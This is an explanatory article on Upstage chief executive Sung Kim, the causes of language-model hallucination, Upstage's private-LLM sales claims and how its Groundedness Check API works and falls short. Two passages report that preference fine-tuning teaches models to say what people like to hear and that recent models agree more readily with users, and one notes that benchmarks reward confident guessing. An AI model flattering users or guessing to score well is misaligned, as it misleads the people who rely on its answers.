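# Sung Kim on LLM hallucination and Upstage's Groundedness Check

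## Sung Kim, Upstage and the problem of hallucination

Sung Kim (Kim Sung-hoon, also known as Hunkim) is a South Korean computer scientist and the co-founder and chief executive of Upstage, a company that sells language models and document-processing software to businesses. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it is given, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. The best-known fault of language models is hallucination, which is output stated as fact that is false or unsupported by the source the model was given. Upstage's offer to corporate customers depends in large part on limiting hallucination by basing answers on documents and checking them against those documents with its Groundedness Check service.

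### From bug prediction to document AI

Kim came to the subject from software engineering. After a doctorate at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 2006 and a postdoctoral post at MIT, he joined the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) in 2009 and remains a professor there, on leave, according to Milken Institute's *Sung Kim*. His thesis was on predicting bugs from a program's history, and HKUST's faculty page *Sung Hun KIM 金成勳* still lists his first research interest as finding faults in programs by mining software repositories, the stored records of every change programmers make to their code. A bug predictor learns from old changes which new ones probably contain a mistake, so that a programmer can check those first. HKUST's *Biography* lists four Distinguished Paper Awards between 2007 and 2014 from SIGSOFT, the software-engineering group of the Association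 for Computing Machinery. Checking a language model's answers somewhat resembles this work, since in both cases a second program checks finished output and flags what probably needs attention. The likeness is loose, because a bug tends to show up eventually when the program runs, while a false sentence still reads perfectly well.

From 2017 to 2020 Kim was the founding head of Clova AI, the artificial-intelligence arm of the South Korean internet company Naver. Haley (2022), in *Upstage founding story*, a company text, credits him with building the team from three people to 150 and says that while there he kept meeting firms with plenty of data and IT staff but no experience of applying AI. Kim gave the same reason for founding Upstage in the company's founding release, *Former Naver Clova Ai Head, Professor Kim Sung-Hoon* (2020), dated 13 October 2020. His co-founders also came from Naver.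 Lee Hwalsuk had led the optical character recognition (OCR) group, which worked on turning pictures of pages into machine-readable text, and Park Eun-jung had led the model team of the translation service Papago.

The new company started with consulting and training. According to Haley, more than 100 companies asked it for advice in less than a year, and they needed document recognition, recommendation systems and search by meaning, but not text generation. Upstage turned its document recognition work into a product called Document AI Pack, which it was offering by May 2023. *Upstage unveils new AI services* (Baek, 2023) described it as an OCR-based processor for fields such as finance, insurance and health care. Early in 2023, Kim released AskUp, a chatbot that combined Upstage's OCR with another company's language model, ChatGPT. He put it together over a weekend, and it drew more than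 350,000 users in 18 days, as reported in The Asia Business Daily's *[AI Revolution] ④ Finding the Latest Information with ChatGPT... Upstage*.

An in-house model followed within the year. The Asia Business Daily's *[Power K-Women] "The AI Boom Has Arrived... Don't Chase the Future*, a profile of Park from October 2023, mentions a model called "Sola" that Upstage had introduced the month before and says it "minimizes hallucinations" (the newspaper's wording, neither Park's nor Kim's). The company now counts a model released on 14 December 2023 as the first of the Solar family. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Unveils Pre-trained LLM 'Sola'... Joins Global Competition*, it had 10.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Upstage kept it compact to serve as a private LLM, a language model that one organisation adapts to its own data and runs under its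 own control.

Today Upstage sells document-processing software and commercial language models. Its current models are Solar Pro 4 and Solar Mini 4, according to *업스테이지, 아마존·AMD 이어 엔비디아 투자 받는다* (이, 2026). In Money Today's *Supplying 'customized AI solutions' like car engines... B2B expansion officially underway*, Choi Hun, the head of Upstage's enterprise division, explained that the company builds tailored systems for large clients, so far mostly in finance, insurance, law and healthcare. It sells these systems by annual subscription and can install them on the client's own servers, he said.

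### Why a fluent model states falsehoods

Clients of this kind usually have the right answer on file already, in a policy, a contract or a medical record. A language model can still get it wrong because of how it learns. In pretraining, the first stage, the model goes through a huge quantity of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the word that did come next. To write, the model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats. Nothing in this process checks whether a sentence is true. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the most basic cause of hallucination is that training aims at a plausible continuation, and the most probable continuation still looks confident when the model lacks the answer.

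Predicting text well and writing true text are different aims. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, illustrate this with the word "tuna". A phone keyboard predicts well if it suggests both "sandwich" and "salad" as the next word, because people type both. But a model writing a sentence about what a certain person ate for lunch will use only one of the two, and the sentence will read equally well whether or not it is true.

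Language models seldom misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn. They can't work out a person's birthday this way, since even ten thousand other birthdays give no clue to it. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model from China, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. The model had evidently learned the format of a birthday without learning anything useful about Kalai's.

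The same paper proves a lower bound on how often such errors must occur. Take a collection of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and use the model itself as the judge: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. Let m be the share of statements that the model misjudges in this way. The share of errors in the text it generates, e, then satisfies

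e ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of plausible-sounding statements that are valid, and |E| is the number that are erroneous. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the statements above the threshold and those statements' share of the training text. For birthdays, the middle term is close to zero because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Ordinary pretraining also keeps δ small. A model that cannot distinguish right birthdays from wrong ones misclassifies nearly half the collection, so 2m approaches one and nearly every birthday the model generates will be false.

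A related result links the error rate to how rarely a fact appears in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained is expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It should get Einstein's right, because that date appears so often. At the other extreme, public training text will hardly ever contain the amount on a particular customer's hospital bill.

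Kalai and colleagues reject the common explanation that a language model hallucinates because it is "just autocomplete". They argue that the errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of language as a whole, not from producing one word at a time, which people also do when they speak, and that the bound applies whatever the model's internal design. They also deny that hallucination is inevitable. A program that had a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, though few people would find it useful.

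Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to remove falsehoods, and this has helped with popular misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But fine-tuning on human preferences teaches a model to produce what people like to hear, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* counts as a separate cause of hallucination. Tests also reward guessing. Of ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On these tests, a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits when it is unsure, and developers compete on the scores.

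### Supported by a document, or true

The natural remedy for a missing fact is to give the model a text that contains it. The context is the source text that a model, or a program that checks a model, receives along with a question or an answer. Often the right passage is somewhere in thousands of files, and a search program has to find it first. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means searching a document store for relevant passages and giving them to the model as context for its answer. Upstage's older business of converting documents to text helps with this, because a search program can't find a clause in a scanned contract until the scan has been turned into text.

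An answer based on a source can misrepresent that source or say something false about the world, and researchers have called both "hallucination". According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Hazel Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026), early work on text generation used the word for output that was unfaithful to a source. With large language models, it spread to false statements about the world, and then to failures of logic and of following instructions. The paper proposes a stricter definition that covers only confident errors and excludes replies such as "I am not sure, but maybe". It audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% limited the term in this way. Any quoted hallucination rate, including a vendor's, therefore depends on which kinds of error were counted.

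An example in *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) shows the difference between the two older senses. A user asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. The answer "Charles Dickens" contradicts the source. Another answer correctly names Jane Austen but adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, a detail that is not in the source. Alansari and Luqman also class this as a hallucination, though they note that the detail may well be true.

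An answer is grounded if a given source text supports all its claims, whether or not that text is true. It is factually accurate if its claims are true. Suppose a swimming pool's website has an automatic assistant that answers from the pool's leaflet. The leaflet lists closing time as nine in the evening, but the pool has since started closing at eight. If the assistant tells a visitor "nine", its answer is grounded but wrong, and a checker that has only the leaflet would pass it. The same checker would reject the accurate answer, "eight", because nothing in the leaflet supports it.

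RAG thus makes answers more accurate only to the extent that the documents are correct and current and the search finds the relevant ones. Similarly, Alansari and Luqman write that hallucination detection methods that consult outside sources work well on factual errors but are extremely sensitive to the quality of those sources. An insurer that leaves last year's policy terms in its document store has the same problem as the swimming pool, but with more money at stake.

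### What a wrong answer costs a business

Someone who asks a chatbot about the plot of an old film loses very little if the reply is wrong, and can always ask again. Kalai and colleagues suggest a scoring rule for tests that allows one to put numbers on the difference. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the level of confidence that the test demands. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is

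p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

and this is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. If a mistake costs as much as a correct answer gains, answering pays at anything over 50% confidence. If it costs nine times as much, the bar rises to 90%. Say an insurer reckons that wrongly promising a customer cover for an operation costs it 99 times what one correct automatic reply saves: its assistant should then keep quiet unless it is more than 99% sure.

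According to the paper, the penalty would ideally match the real harm, but harm varies with the problem, the application and the users, so no general test can set it. Whether a model is "reliable enough for business use" is therefore a separate question from whether its answers are grounded or factually accurate, because it depends on how much harm errors cause as well as how often they occur. The same model may be good enough for the film fan and unusable for the insurer. Unanswered questions also cost the insurer money, since every "I don't know" sends a customer to a human employee.

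The harm also falls on different people. A casual user who believes a chatbot's mistake mostly harms himself, and he knows that he is talking to a chatbot. A customer who writes to a bank or an insurer takes the reply as the company's word, acts on it, and comes back to the company when it proves false. Hazel Kim and colleagues point out that a confident error gives the reader no cue to check it, and that as models learn to admit doubt more often, a growing share of the remaining errors are confident ones. A business also faces more errors because it handles more requests. At one mistake in a hundred, a person who asks ten questions a month will meet one roughly every ten months, while an insurer with 10,000 claims a month has a hundred to find each month.

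In claims processing, there may be no one reading at the point where a mistake enters. On its page about insurance claims, Upstage describes one component that extracts the content of insurance and medical files and a second that arranges the key data into fields for review and processing. A wrong treatment date or a misplaced decimal point then becomes a database entry and no longer looks like a statement someone might doubt. As a result, the insurer may pay money it does not owe or reject a claim it should pay.

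Kim expects more work to be done by agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps on their own. "Chat-based services are already becoming a thing of the past," he told reporters in June 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Upstage launches AI agent strategy with new ecosystem push*). One of Upstage's agents, the desktop agent Loom, reads the documents, spreadsheets and PDFs in a work folder together and produces finished work from them (이, 2026, *업스테이지, 하반기 AI 모델 2연타…상용 시장 공략 속도*). A mistake in an early step can carry through to the end product, and the person who receives it may never have seen the passage that the agent misread.

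Upstage's own products allow for this. Upstage Studio, its workflow tool for document-heavy industries, has a built-in review stage at which teams must "correct, approve, and refine outputs", according to Kasey Roh, Upstage's US chief executive. It also keeps audit logs so that a client can trace what happened. Upstage (2026) announced both features in its launch release. This review catches errors but takes up staff time, which most buyers are trying to save. Choi told Money Today that Korean companies often set their budget for such a system by how much work it will save their employees. Each answer that an employee still has to check against the file reduces that saving.

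## Kim's case that hallucination holds back business use

In 2023, Upstage's answer to these problems was the private LLM, which Kim presented on 2 November at SDF 2023, a conference in Seoul. The abstract of his talk, *The World's Best Private LLM, Created with the Right Data* (2023), says private LLMs attract interest because they learn only from a company's internal data, which is supposed to rule out leaks, and because they are designed to prevent hallucinations. The abstract refers to Upstage in the third person, so neither claim can be treated as a quotation from Kim.

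None of Kim's few remarks quoted below, which run from May 2023 to December 2026, calls hallucination a central barrier to business use or contains the word, though he may have said so on another occasion. Lee Hwalsuk, Upstage's chief technology officer, did make the point in print. In *Insights from a CTO Entering the World of Large Language Models*, Upstage's review of the year dated 22 December 2023, he names two of the biggest concerns about language models and puts hallucination first. (The English page has "illusion", evidently a literal translation of the Korean 환각.) His other concern is that companies want a model of their own, which they can control without security problems.

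### Kim's statements in date order

Upstage held its first press briefing on 16 May 2023. In *Answering All the World's Questions*, The Asia Business Daily's reporter explained that ChatGPT sometimes presents false information as true because its training data stopped before 2021. Kim's quoted remarks were about how much users enjoy chat services. He was launching AskUp Seargest, which gave ChatGPT current data from client companies so that the version for the bookseller Kyobo could recommend new books. On 15 June, a vice minister of science and ICT visited Upstage and discussed its efforts against hallucination, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Park Yoon-gyu, 2nd Vice Minister of Science and ICT, Visits Upstage*. Lee was again the company's quoted spokesman, and in Upstage's own account of the visit he linked the growing debate about AI ethics and reliability to ChatGPT's hallucination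 and hate speech.

Over the next year and a half, Upstage and the press repeatedly said that private LLMs hallucinate less, in texts that quoted Kim on other subjects. In KED Global's *S.Korean LLM by Upstage beats global benchmark ChatGPT* (2023), published on 1 August, the reporter wrote that private AI was gaining ground because of its reputation for a lower risk of hallucination, while Kim spoke of leading the private AI market. On 11 September, Upstage (2023) announced a contract to build a private LLM for the e-commerce company ConnectWave. It called data leaks and hallucinations "chronic problems" of generative AI, and quoted Kim as saying that "a good LLM is created with good data".

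He came closer to the subject the next day in Washington. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Presents as Korea's Representative at the Korea-US ICT Policy Forum* paraphrases him as saying that Upstage shared revenue with the providers of its training data, that this brought in high-quality data, and that such data made AI output more trustworthy.

In February 2024, Upstage (2024) announced an agreement with K Bank and two telecoms partners, KT and kt cloud, and named hallucination as one of the concerns it would address. Kim said only that Upstage's technology would make industries more competitive. That June, after signing a contract with a securities firm, he spoke of sectors "where high security and trust are essential" (The Asia Business Daily, *Upstage Develops Specialized Generative AI Service for Shinhan Investment Corp*). His keynote later that month was about fine-tuning, and Park's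 (2024) summary in *Recap for Upstage AI Talk Shows in 2024* does not mention hallucination. In a December release published by Amazon (2024), he said the new model Solar Pro handled medical, financial and legal documents "with high accuracy and efficiency".

Communications teams usually draft or polish the quotations in press releases, so the missing word is weak evidence of what Kim thinks. He also ran the company that was making the stronger claims. Still, "trust" is broader than hallucination, because a bank may distrust a system for security reasons alone.

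By June 2026 Kim was talking mostly about agents and AI as a national strategic asset. Avoiding hallucination came up at that month's media day as a goal for Daum, the web portal Upstage had taken over. Daum wants to combine Solar with actual databases to answer searches about shopping, restaurants and property without hallucination. 이 (2026), in *[종합] AI 모델부터 포털까지…업스테이지 컴퍼니, 에이전트 시대 연다*, reported this goal without attributing it to Kim.

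Kim's most direct and most recent statement about dependable answers came on 3 December 2026, when he said AI must be able to give answers that match the latest information if people are to trust it at work and in daily life. He was speaking about factual accuracy, not groundedness. 김동원 (2026), in *업스테이지, AI 정보 최신성 검증하는 한국어 벤치마크 2종 공개*, quoted him on the release of two Korean benchmarks. One of them, Ko-FreshQA, has 3,550 questions whose correct answers change over time, such as the central bank's interest rate.

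### The argument for a private LLM

Upstage's sales argument starts from firms' need for answers they can depend on. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Gemini, are built for any task and user and will invent some of their answers, so firms hesitate to use them. Upstage argues that a model tied to the firm's own data removes this obstacle.

Dependable answers matter, but errors do less harm in some tasks than in others. Shinhan, for example, wanted a model that could draft reports, summarise information and translate, and an analyst who asks for a summary can check it before passing it on.

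Many people outside Upstage also thought at the time that invented answers held back the use of language models. 박 and 이 (2024), in *챗GPT 등장 이후 인공지능 환각 연구의 문헌 검토*, reviewed 654 computer-science papers on hallucination from December 2022 to January 2024 and called it a big barrier to the use of large models. 안 (2026), in *AI 거짓 정보 줄었는데 아부 늘었다?*, reported on an analysis of 20 models which found that they now cite non-existent papers and get simple sums wrong less often, but agree more readily with the user. An employee who misreads a contract and asks the model to confirm the reading may now be more likely to be told it is right. General-purpose models therefore still make errors that matter to a business, but ChatGPT's error rate in 2023 is no longer a fair measure of theirs.

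### Whether hallucination is what holds firms back

The claim that firms hold back because of hallucination has the least evidence. In an undated notice for an article about chatbots, Upstage described corporate customers who had hesitated "due to security issues or hallucinations". These two worries call for different remedies. A firm that bans ChatGPT because employees might paste client files into it would keep the ban even if the model never made a mistake. A private LLM addresses that worry directly because it runs under the firm's own control, so a firm's decision to buy one doesn't prove that hallucination had been the obstacle.

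Business customers face other burdens besides hallucination. Writing about an Upstage press conference in April 2025, Bizhankook listed customisation, logging, privacy and security as problems that big technology companies leave to the business customer, but did not include invented answers. Choi's account of how Korean companies set their budgets suggests that cost matters too.

Some firms did not hold back. Kim told the May 2023 briefing that more than 100 companies were already waiting for AskUp Seargest, a service built on ChatGPT. Upstage's group now includes Timely, whose platform gives business customers access to 70 models from 12 developers, including Solar, according to 이. K Bank took a year to get from its agreement to a working private LLM, which it announced on 26 February 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *K Bank Introduces First Financial Specialized Private LLM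 in Internet Banking*. But a bank has to adapt, secure and test any new system, so the delay is weak evidence of whether hallucination held K Bank back.

Hallucination plausibly deters some firms from using language models, probably banks and insurers more than most. But Upstage's releases on ConnectWave and K Bank give no grounds for ranking it above security, cost or the difficulty of connecting a model to existing systems. A proper test would be a survey that states its sample size and asks firms that had delayed or abandoned language-model projects to rank wrong answers against these other obstacles, but the releases cite none.

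### What training on company data changes

According to the ConnectWave release, a private LLM prevents leaks and hallucinations "by learning only the company's internal data", but Upstage's models also learn from general text. For K Bank, the plan was to fine-tune Solar on financial data, which means training an existing model further. Solar had already learned from a large body of general text, and most firms' files alone would be far too little to teach a model to write. A private LLM therefore keeps what it learned in pretraining, including the tendency to produce a likely continuation when it lacks the answer.

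Fine-tuning can reduce some errors. A firm's product names, abbreviations and standard procedures appear often in its files, so a model can learn them as it learns spelling. Isolated facts are harder to learn because one customer's deductible, for example, may appear in a single record among millions. The difficulty is similar to the one Kalai and colleagues describe with birthdays, although their result does not give an error rate for a fine-tuned model.

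ConnectWave's model learned from data on 1.4 billion products, according to Amazon's *upstage launches small language model on aws*. A model trained on company data like this could still invent facts. Suppose a shopper asks what a certain laptop weighs. The model has learned that laptops of this type weigh between one and two kilograms, but not what this one weighs, and it answers 1.3. Before the extra training, it might have invented a laptop that does not exist. The shopper is less likely to notice a believable but invented weight for a real laptop.

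Facts stored in a model's parameters also go out of date. If an insurer changes its terms in March, a model trained in January will still have the old ones, but a search program can find the new document once it is added to the document store. Upstage's second new benchmark, Ko-RealtimeQA, takes new questions from government policy news each month and separately measures how well a model answers from its training alone and with search results.

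Lee's review of 2023 also treats hallucination and private LLMs separately. His remedy for hallucination is RAG. In the method he describes, an embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system converts the question the same way, finds the passages whose vectors are closest, and passes them to the language model. Lee adds that this works better with well-structured text, which Upstage's document business helps provide. He lists control, data security and cost as the strengths of private LLMs, but not preventing hallucination. He also wrote that few business cases existed anywhere in the world, and that it remained to be verified whether a private LLM could match ChatGPT within a limited field. Seven weeks earlier, the SDF abstract had presented private LLMs as game changers.

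Upstage claimed one early success in September 2023, when it announced a chatbot for the lecture company Sebasi (Upstage, 2023). The chatbot had learned from Sebasi's lectures, and Upstage said it hallucinated less than general-purpose models, but gave no figures and described no test. Upstage had also tuned the chatbot's instructions, so any reduction may not have come from the lecture data alone. The chatbot was developed from AskUp, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 at the time, according to KED Global. The comparison may thus have been between a general-purpose model with Sebasi's material and one without it. In the standard company description at the end of the same release, Upstage made the stronger claim that its private LLM "solves hallucination".

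### The 1 Trillion Token Club

Upstage also wanted better data for the base model that it adapts for each client. On 14 August 2023 it launched the 1 Trillion Token Club, or 1T Club, an alliance to collect a trillion tokens of Korean text. Language models process text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. Each partner had to contribute at least 100 million words from sources such as books, news articles and reports, according to Upstage's *Building a Native LLM* (2023). At one token per word, reaching the target would take 10,000 partners each giving the minimum. Korean words often break into several tokens, so the number needed would be lower, but probably still in the thousands.

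Partners could use Upstage's model for free, up to the number of tokens they gave, and received a share of the profits from paid access. Upstage explained on its recruiting page, *Up 1 Trillion Token Club is looking for partners!*, that it counts tokens after cleaning the data, which gives partners a reason to supply usable text. The Ministry of Food and Drug Safety agreed to join in December 2023. Upstage (2023) promised to use partners' data only for training and to keep anyone from extracting the original text.

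The club was a response to a shortage of Korean training text. Upstage said that Korean made up 100 million tokens, or 0.01697%, of the training text for GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. Those figures imply a total of about 590 billion tokens, so the 45 trillion English tokens mentioned in the same release cannot be right, but Korean was plainly a tiny part. In Upstage's *starview vol 9 achieving world no 1 in llm performance*, the engineer Kim Sang-hoon (not the chief executive) said that training a good model takes at least a trillion tokens and that licensing made it hard to collect that much Korean. His colleague Song Won-ho, who was more concerned with quality, compared training a model to teaching a three-year-old to read, for which he would choose classic literature over YouTube comments.

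At the launch, Sung Kim spoke of protecting data providers' rights and building models that capture Korean culture and sentiment. He made the link to trustworthy output a month later in Washington. Upstage made the explicit claim about hallucination in the company text of its December 2024 release on Solar Pro, crediting training data from the club with making answers more accurate and "mitigating 'AI hallucinations'", again without figures.

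The claim is plausible for public facts about Korea. A local regulation that appears once or never in mostly English training text may appear many times in a trillion Korean tokens. By Kalai and colleagues' reasoning, a model should then get it right more often. A model that reads Korean better should also misread fewer Korean documents given to it as context. But more public text cannot teach a model what is in a client's private files, and Korean newspapers and reports also contain mistakes.

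To measure the effect, Upstage could train two models of the same size, one with the club's text and one without, and ask both the same Korean questions. Outside researchers had little to test the claim with. According to *K-HALU*, which introduced a Korean hallucination benchmark in 2025, Korean lacked public test sets for checking whether a model's knowledge-based answers are faithful. Upstage's two new benchmarks instead test whether answers in Korean are up to date.

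## How the Groundedness Check works and what its verdict means

Upstage's Groundedness Check is meant to help customers find invented answers by comparing each finished answer with a source text. Better training data may reduce the number of invented answers, but it doesn't help a customer find the ones that remain. The check is an API, which means a customer's program sends text to Upstage's servers and gets a result back. Upstage documented it in 2024 and may since have withdrawn it.

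### One call, step by step

The customer's program sends the checker a context and an answer to check against it. According to Upstage's API documentation page, *Groundedness Check*, the result is "grounded", "notGrounded" or "notSure". The checker returns "notSure" when it can't clearly determine whether the context supports the answer. A request with two contexts produces an error, so a program that has found several relevant passages must first join them into one text.

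Upstage's example uses a short passage that lists the peak of Mauna Kea, a volcano in Hawaii, at 4,207.3 metres above sea level. The answer to check is "Mauna Kea is 5,207.3 meters tall." The two heights differ by one digit, and the API returns "notGrounded".

A language model makes this comparison. The documented version, which Upstage released on 2 May 2024, uses Solar Mini, a compact model in the Solar family, and writes its verdict as ordinary text. In the example, Upstage counts 132 input tokens and three output tokens. The passage and the answer total only 40 words, so the input probably also contains instructions that Upstage adds. The API does not yet supply the probabilities behind the verdict, so a customer can't tell a narrow "grounded" from a clear one. An example for an unofficial software library, tryAGI's *Groundedness Check*, shows a yes-or-no result with a score and a reason,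 which conflicts with Upstage's documentation.

The Groundedness Check's two inputs don't include the user's question, so it can't judge whether an answer is relevant to that question. If a visitor asks when the swimming pool closes and the assistant replies with the water temperature from the leaflet, the reply is grounded but doesn't answer the question. The description of the API's connector in LangChain, an open-source toolkit for building applications on language models, nonetheless says that answers will be "not only relevant" but also in line with the context.

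The model accepts up to 32,768 tokens, or very roughly 24,000 English words (fewer in Korean), which is plenty for a handful of passages. According to OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, Upstage's current Solar Pro 4 accepts 524,000 tokens, 16 times as many. A customer who gives Solar Pro 4 a whole archive of contracts would have to choose which parts to send to the checker, and a good answer would fail the check if the customer left out the clause that supports it.

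### Why the same answer can get two verdicts

Language models usually pick each token at random, in proportion to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. The model first computes a score z for every possible next token. The probability of picking token i at temperature T is then

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. A low temperature favours the top-scoring token more strongly, and as T approaches zero the model picks that token every time. Upstage's default is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 2, although its Mauna Kea example sets 0.5.

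At a temperature of 0.7, the same context and answer can therefore get different verdicts on different calls. As a simplified example, assume the checker makes a single choice between "notGrounded" and "grounded", with probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1. At 0.7, these become about 64% and 36%, so more than one call in three returns the less likely verdict. In a clearer case, with probabilities of 99% and 1% at a temperature of 1, only about one call in 700 does so at 0.7. Verdicts are therefore least repeatable for borderline answers, where a customer most needs the check.

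A customer who wants consistent verdicts can set the temperature to zero, or close to it. If the programmer doesn't choose a value, LangChain's connector leaves the temperature unset, and Upstage's default presumably applies. Even at zero, the checker could still be wrong, and it would then make the same mistake each time.

### The check inside a RAG pipeline

*(Almost) Zero hallucination with RAG and Groundedness Check*, a company post by Upstage's Eujeong Choi dated 8 March 2024, describes a pipeline in which the check comes last. (She is not Choi Hun, the head of the enterprise division.) After the language model writes an answer from the retrieved passages, the checker compares the answer with those passages before the user sees it. If the answer fails, the language model tries again.

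Choi gives the example of a film service whose chatbot recommends "Screaming in the Woods", a horror film that does not exist. If the retrieved passages list only real films, the checker should reject the recommendation, and the model can choose a title from the list instead.

The bare verdict gives the model little help with its second attempt, because it doesn't identify the claim that failed. According to Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, customers of Microsoft's equivalent in 2024 could choose between a fast mode that returned only true or false and a slower reasoning mode that explained which segments lacked support. The reasoning mode required a separate GPT model. Microsoft guaranteed the quality of the analysis only for English, so a Korean bank had some reason to look at Upstage, whose Solar Mini handled both Korean and English.

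Retries also give a bad answer more chances to pass. In the borderline case above, an ungrounded answer has a 36% chance of passing. If the model keeps producing essentially the same answer, the chance that it passes at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.64³, or about 74%. A customer can guard against this by limiting the number of attempts and then sending the question to an employee. The customer also has to decide how to handle "notSure". Treating it as a failure is safer but leaves more questions unanswered.

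### Whether Upstage still offers the API

Upstage has probably stopped offering the check as a separate public API. In July 2026, its developer index listed APIs for chat, document parsing, data extraction, classification, embedding and agents, but no groundedness check. The omission doesn't confirm that Upstage withdrew the check, and the old service may still work for existing customers.

LangChain's pages suggest the opposite. LangChain's *Upstage groundedness check integration* still included the Mauna Kea example in July 2026, and in November LangChain still listed the check among Upstage's features. But these pages are weaker evidence than Upstage's own list, because outside projects often leave old instructions online and these pages send readers to Upstage's former developer site for a key.

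Upstage could have withdrawn the check without announcing it. Upstage's 2024 model list, *Getting started*, marks the groundedness model as "beta". The company's *Terms of Use* (2026) require at least 30 days' notice before it ends an outdated API version, but allow it to discontinue a beta version without notice. A test call with a valid key would show whether the check is still available.

### What "grounded" leaves open

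Upstage introduces the check by warning that language models can produce "factually incorrect (i.e., ungrounded)" responses, which treats the two terms as equivalent. The Mauna Kea example doesn't show how they differ, because the figure of 5,207.3 metres is both false and unsupported by the passage.

Other vendors also do not clearly separate groundedness from factual accuracy. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a score for how well given texts support an answer as a measure of "overall accuracy", and Microsoft recommends its tool for confirming that answers in education are factually accurate. Yet Kenthapadi, Sameki (who worked at Microsoft) and Taly (who worked at Google) distinguish grounding from factuality in *Grounding and Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2024).

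The four cases below show how much the two can differ. The verdicts follow from the definition of groundedness and are not observed outputs of Upstage's checker, which could misapply the definition.

Suppose first that the passage about Mauna Kea has a misprint and gives the height as 5,207.3 metres. The answer "5,207.3 meters" is now grounded, though still false. A checker that runs on a language model might reject the answer because the model learned the real height in pretraining, but it would then be evaluating the source, which is not its task.

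If the check is given the correct passage again, and the answer is that Mauna Kea rises more than 9,000 metres from its base on the sea floor, the right verdict is "notGrounded". The answer is true, but the passage mentions only the height above sea level. A business may well accept having some true answers rejected. An insurer, for example, wants its assistant to answer from the policy, and a true statement that nobody can trace to the policy is of limited use in a dispute.

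If a source is outdated, like the swimming pool's old leaflet, the checker could catch the error only if the context also contained newer information or at least a date. LangChain's connector makes that less likely because it passes on each document's text but not its stored labels, which may include the date. Google lets customers attach labels such as author and title to each source text.

The two Korean benchmarks that Upstage released in December 2026 test for this kind of error. 김동원 reported that existing tests were often in English or had answers that never changed, so they could miss a model that presented old information as current. Ko-FreshQA has 550 questions for development and 3,000 for a leaderboard, in ten fields that include politics, the economy and sport. Upstage sorted the questions by how fast the answer changes, how many steps of reasoning they need and whether they contain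 a false premise. It plans to review all the answers once a year. That is too seldom for a question about an interest rate, unless Upstage updates such questions between reviews. Ko-RealtimeQA has had a new round for each month since June 2026, partly so that models can't score well by memorising old answers.

Both benchmarks are free to use, but the announcement included no scores for Solar or any other model. They test whether a model's answers are current, not whether a checker's verdicts are right. If the retrieved article is old, a model could fail a Ko-FreshQA question with an answer that a groundedness checker would rightly pass.

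The last case is a long answer with one bad claim, such as an assistant's ten-sentence summary of an insurance policy that is correct except for one sentence, which invents a waiting period. The check should return "notGrounded" for the whole summary. An employee then has to search all ten sentences for the mistake, or the model has to rewrite them all.

Google's tool treats each sentence as a claim. It gives the whole answer a score from 0 to 1, which loosely approximates the share of supported claims, and can also score each claim and cite the passages that support it. In one of Google's examples, a two-sentence answer about the film *Titanic* correctly names James Cameron as the director in the first sentence, but the second names Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet as the stars, while the source names Leonardo DiCaprio and Winslet. Google counts a partly true sentence as ungrounded, so the answer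 scores 0.54 and the second sentence gets no citation, which shows an employee which sentence to correct.

An overall score can hide a single invented claim. The ten-sentence policy summary would score about 0.9, so a company that accepts everything above 0.8 would send the invented waiting period to its customer. Upstage's single verdict is stricter here, provided the checker detects the error. A company using Google's tool can avoid the problem by requiring every claim to pass.

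### The "nearly zero" claim

In a March 2024 post, Choi wrote that the check "considerably lowers the chance of hallucination to nearly zero" and that validating answers before delivery guarantees their precision. She gave no hallucination rate with or without the check and described no test. The post describes two client projects, neither of which measured hallucination. One was a search system for about 80 million press documents from more than 30 years, and the result she reports is fast retrieval. The other was a chatbot with a fixed personality for an entertainment company. Choi made the claim eight weeks before Upstage released the version of the checker described in its documentation, so it can't rest on tests of that release.

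How close to zero a check can bring the error rate depends on how often the model errs and how well the checker works. In an invented case, a model writes 1,000 answers, of which 100 are ungrounded. The checker catches 80 of these and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 good ones. The company delivers the remaining 875 answers, of which 20, or 2.3%, are still ungrounded. In general, the share of delivered answers that are ungrounded is

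u = b(1 − s) / [b(1 − s) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

where b is the share of ungrounded answers before the check, s is the share of these that the checker catches, and f is the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. Here b is 10%, s is 80% and f is 5%.

Cutting ungrounded answers from 10% to 2.3% is a large improvement, but 2.3% is not nearly zero. If "nearly zero" means one ungrounded answer in every thousand delivered, the checker would have to catch about 99.1% of ungrounded answers instead of 80%. If an insurer answers only when it is more than 99% sure, having 97.7% of delivered answers grounded would not be enough, even if every grounded answer were true.

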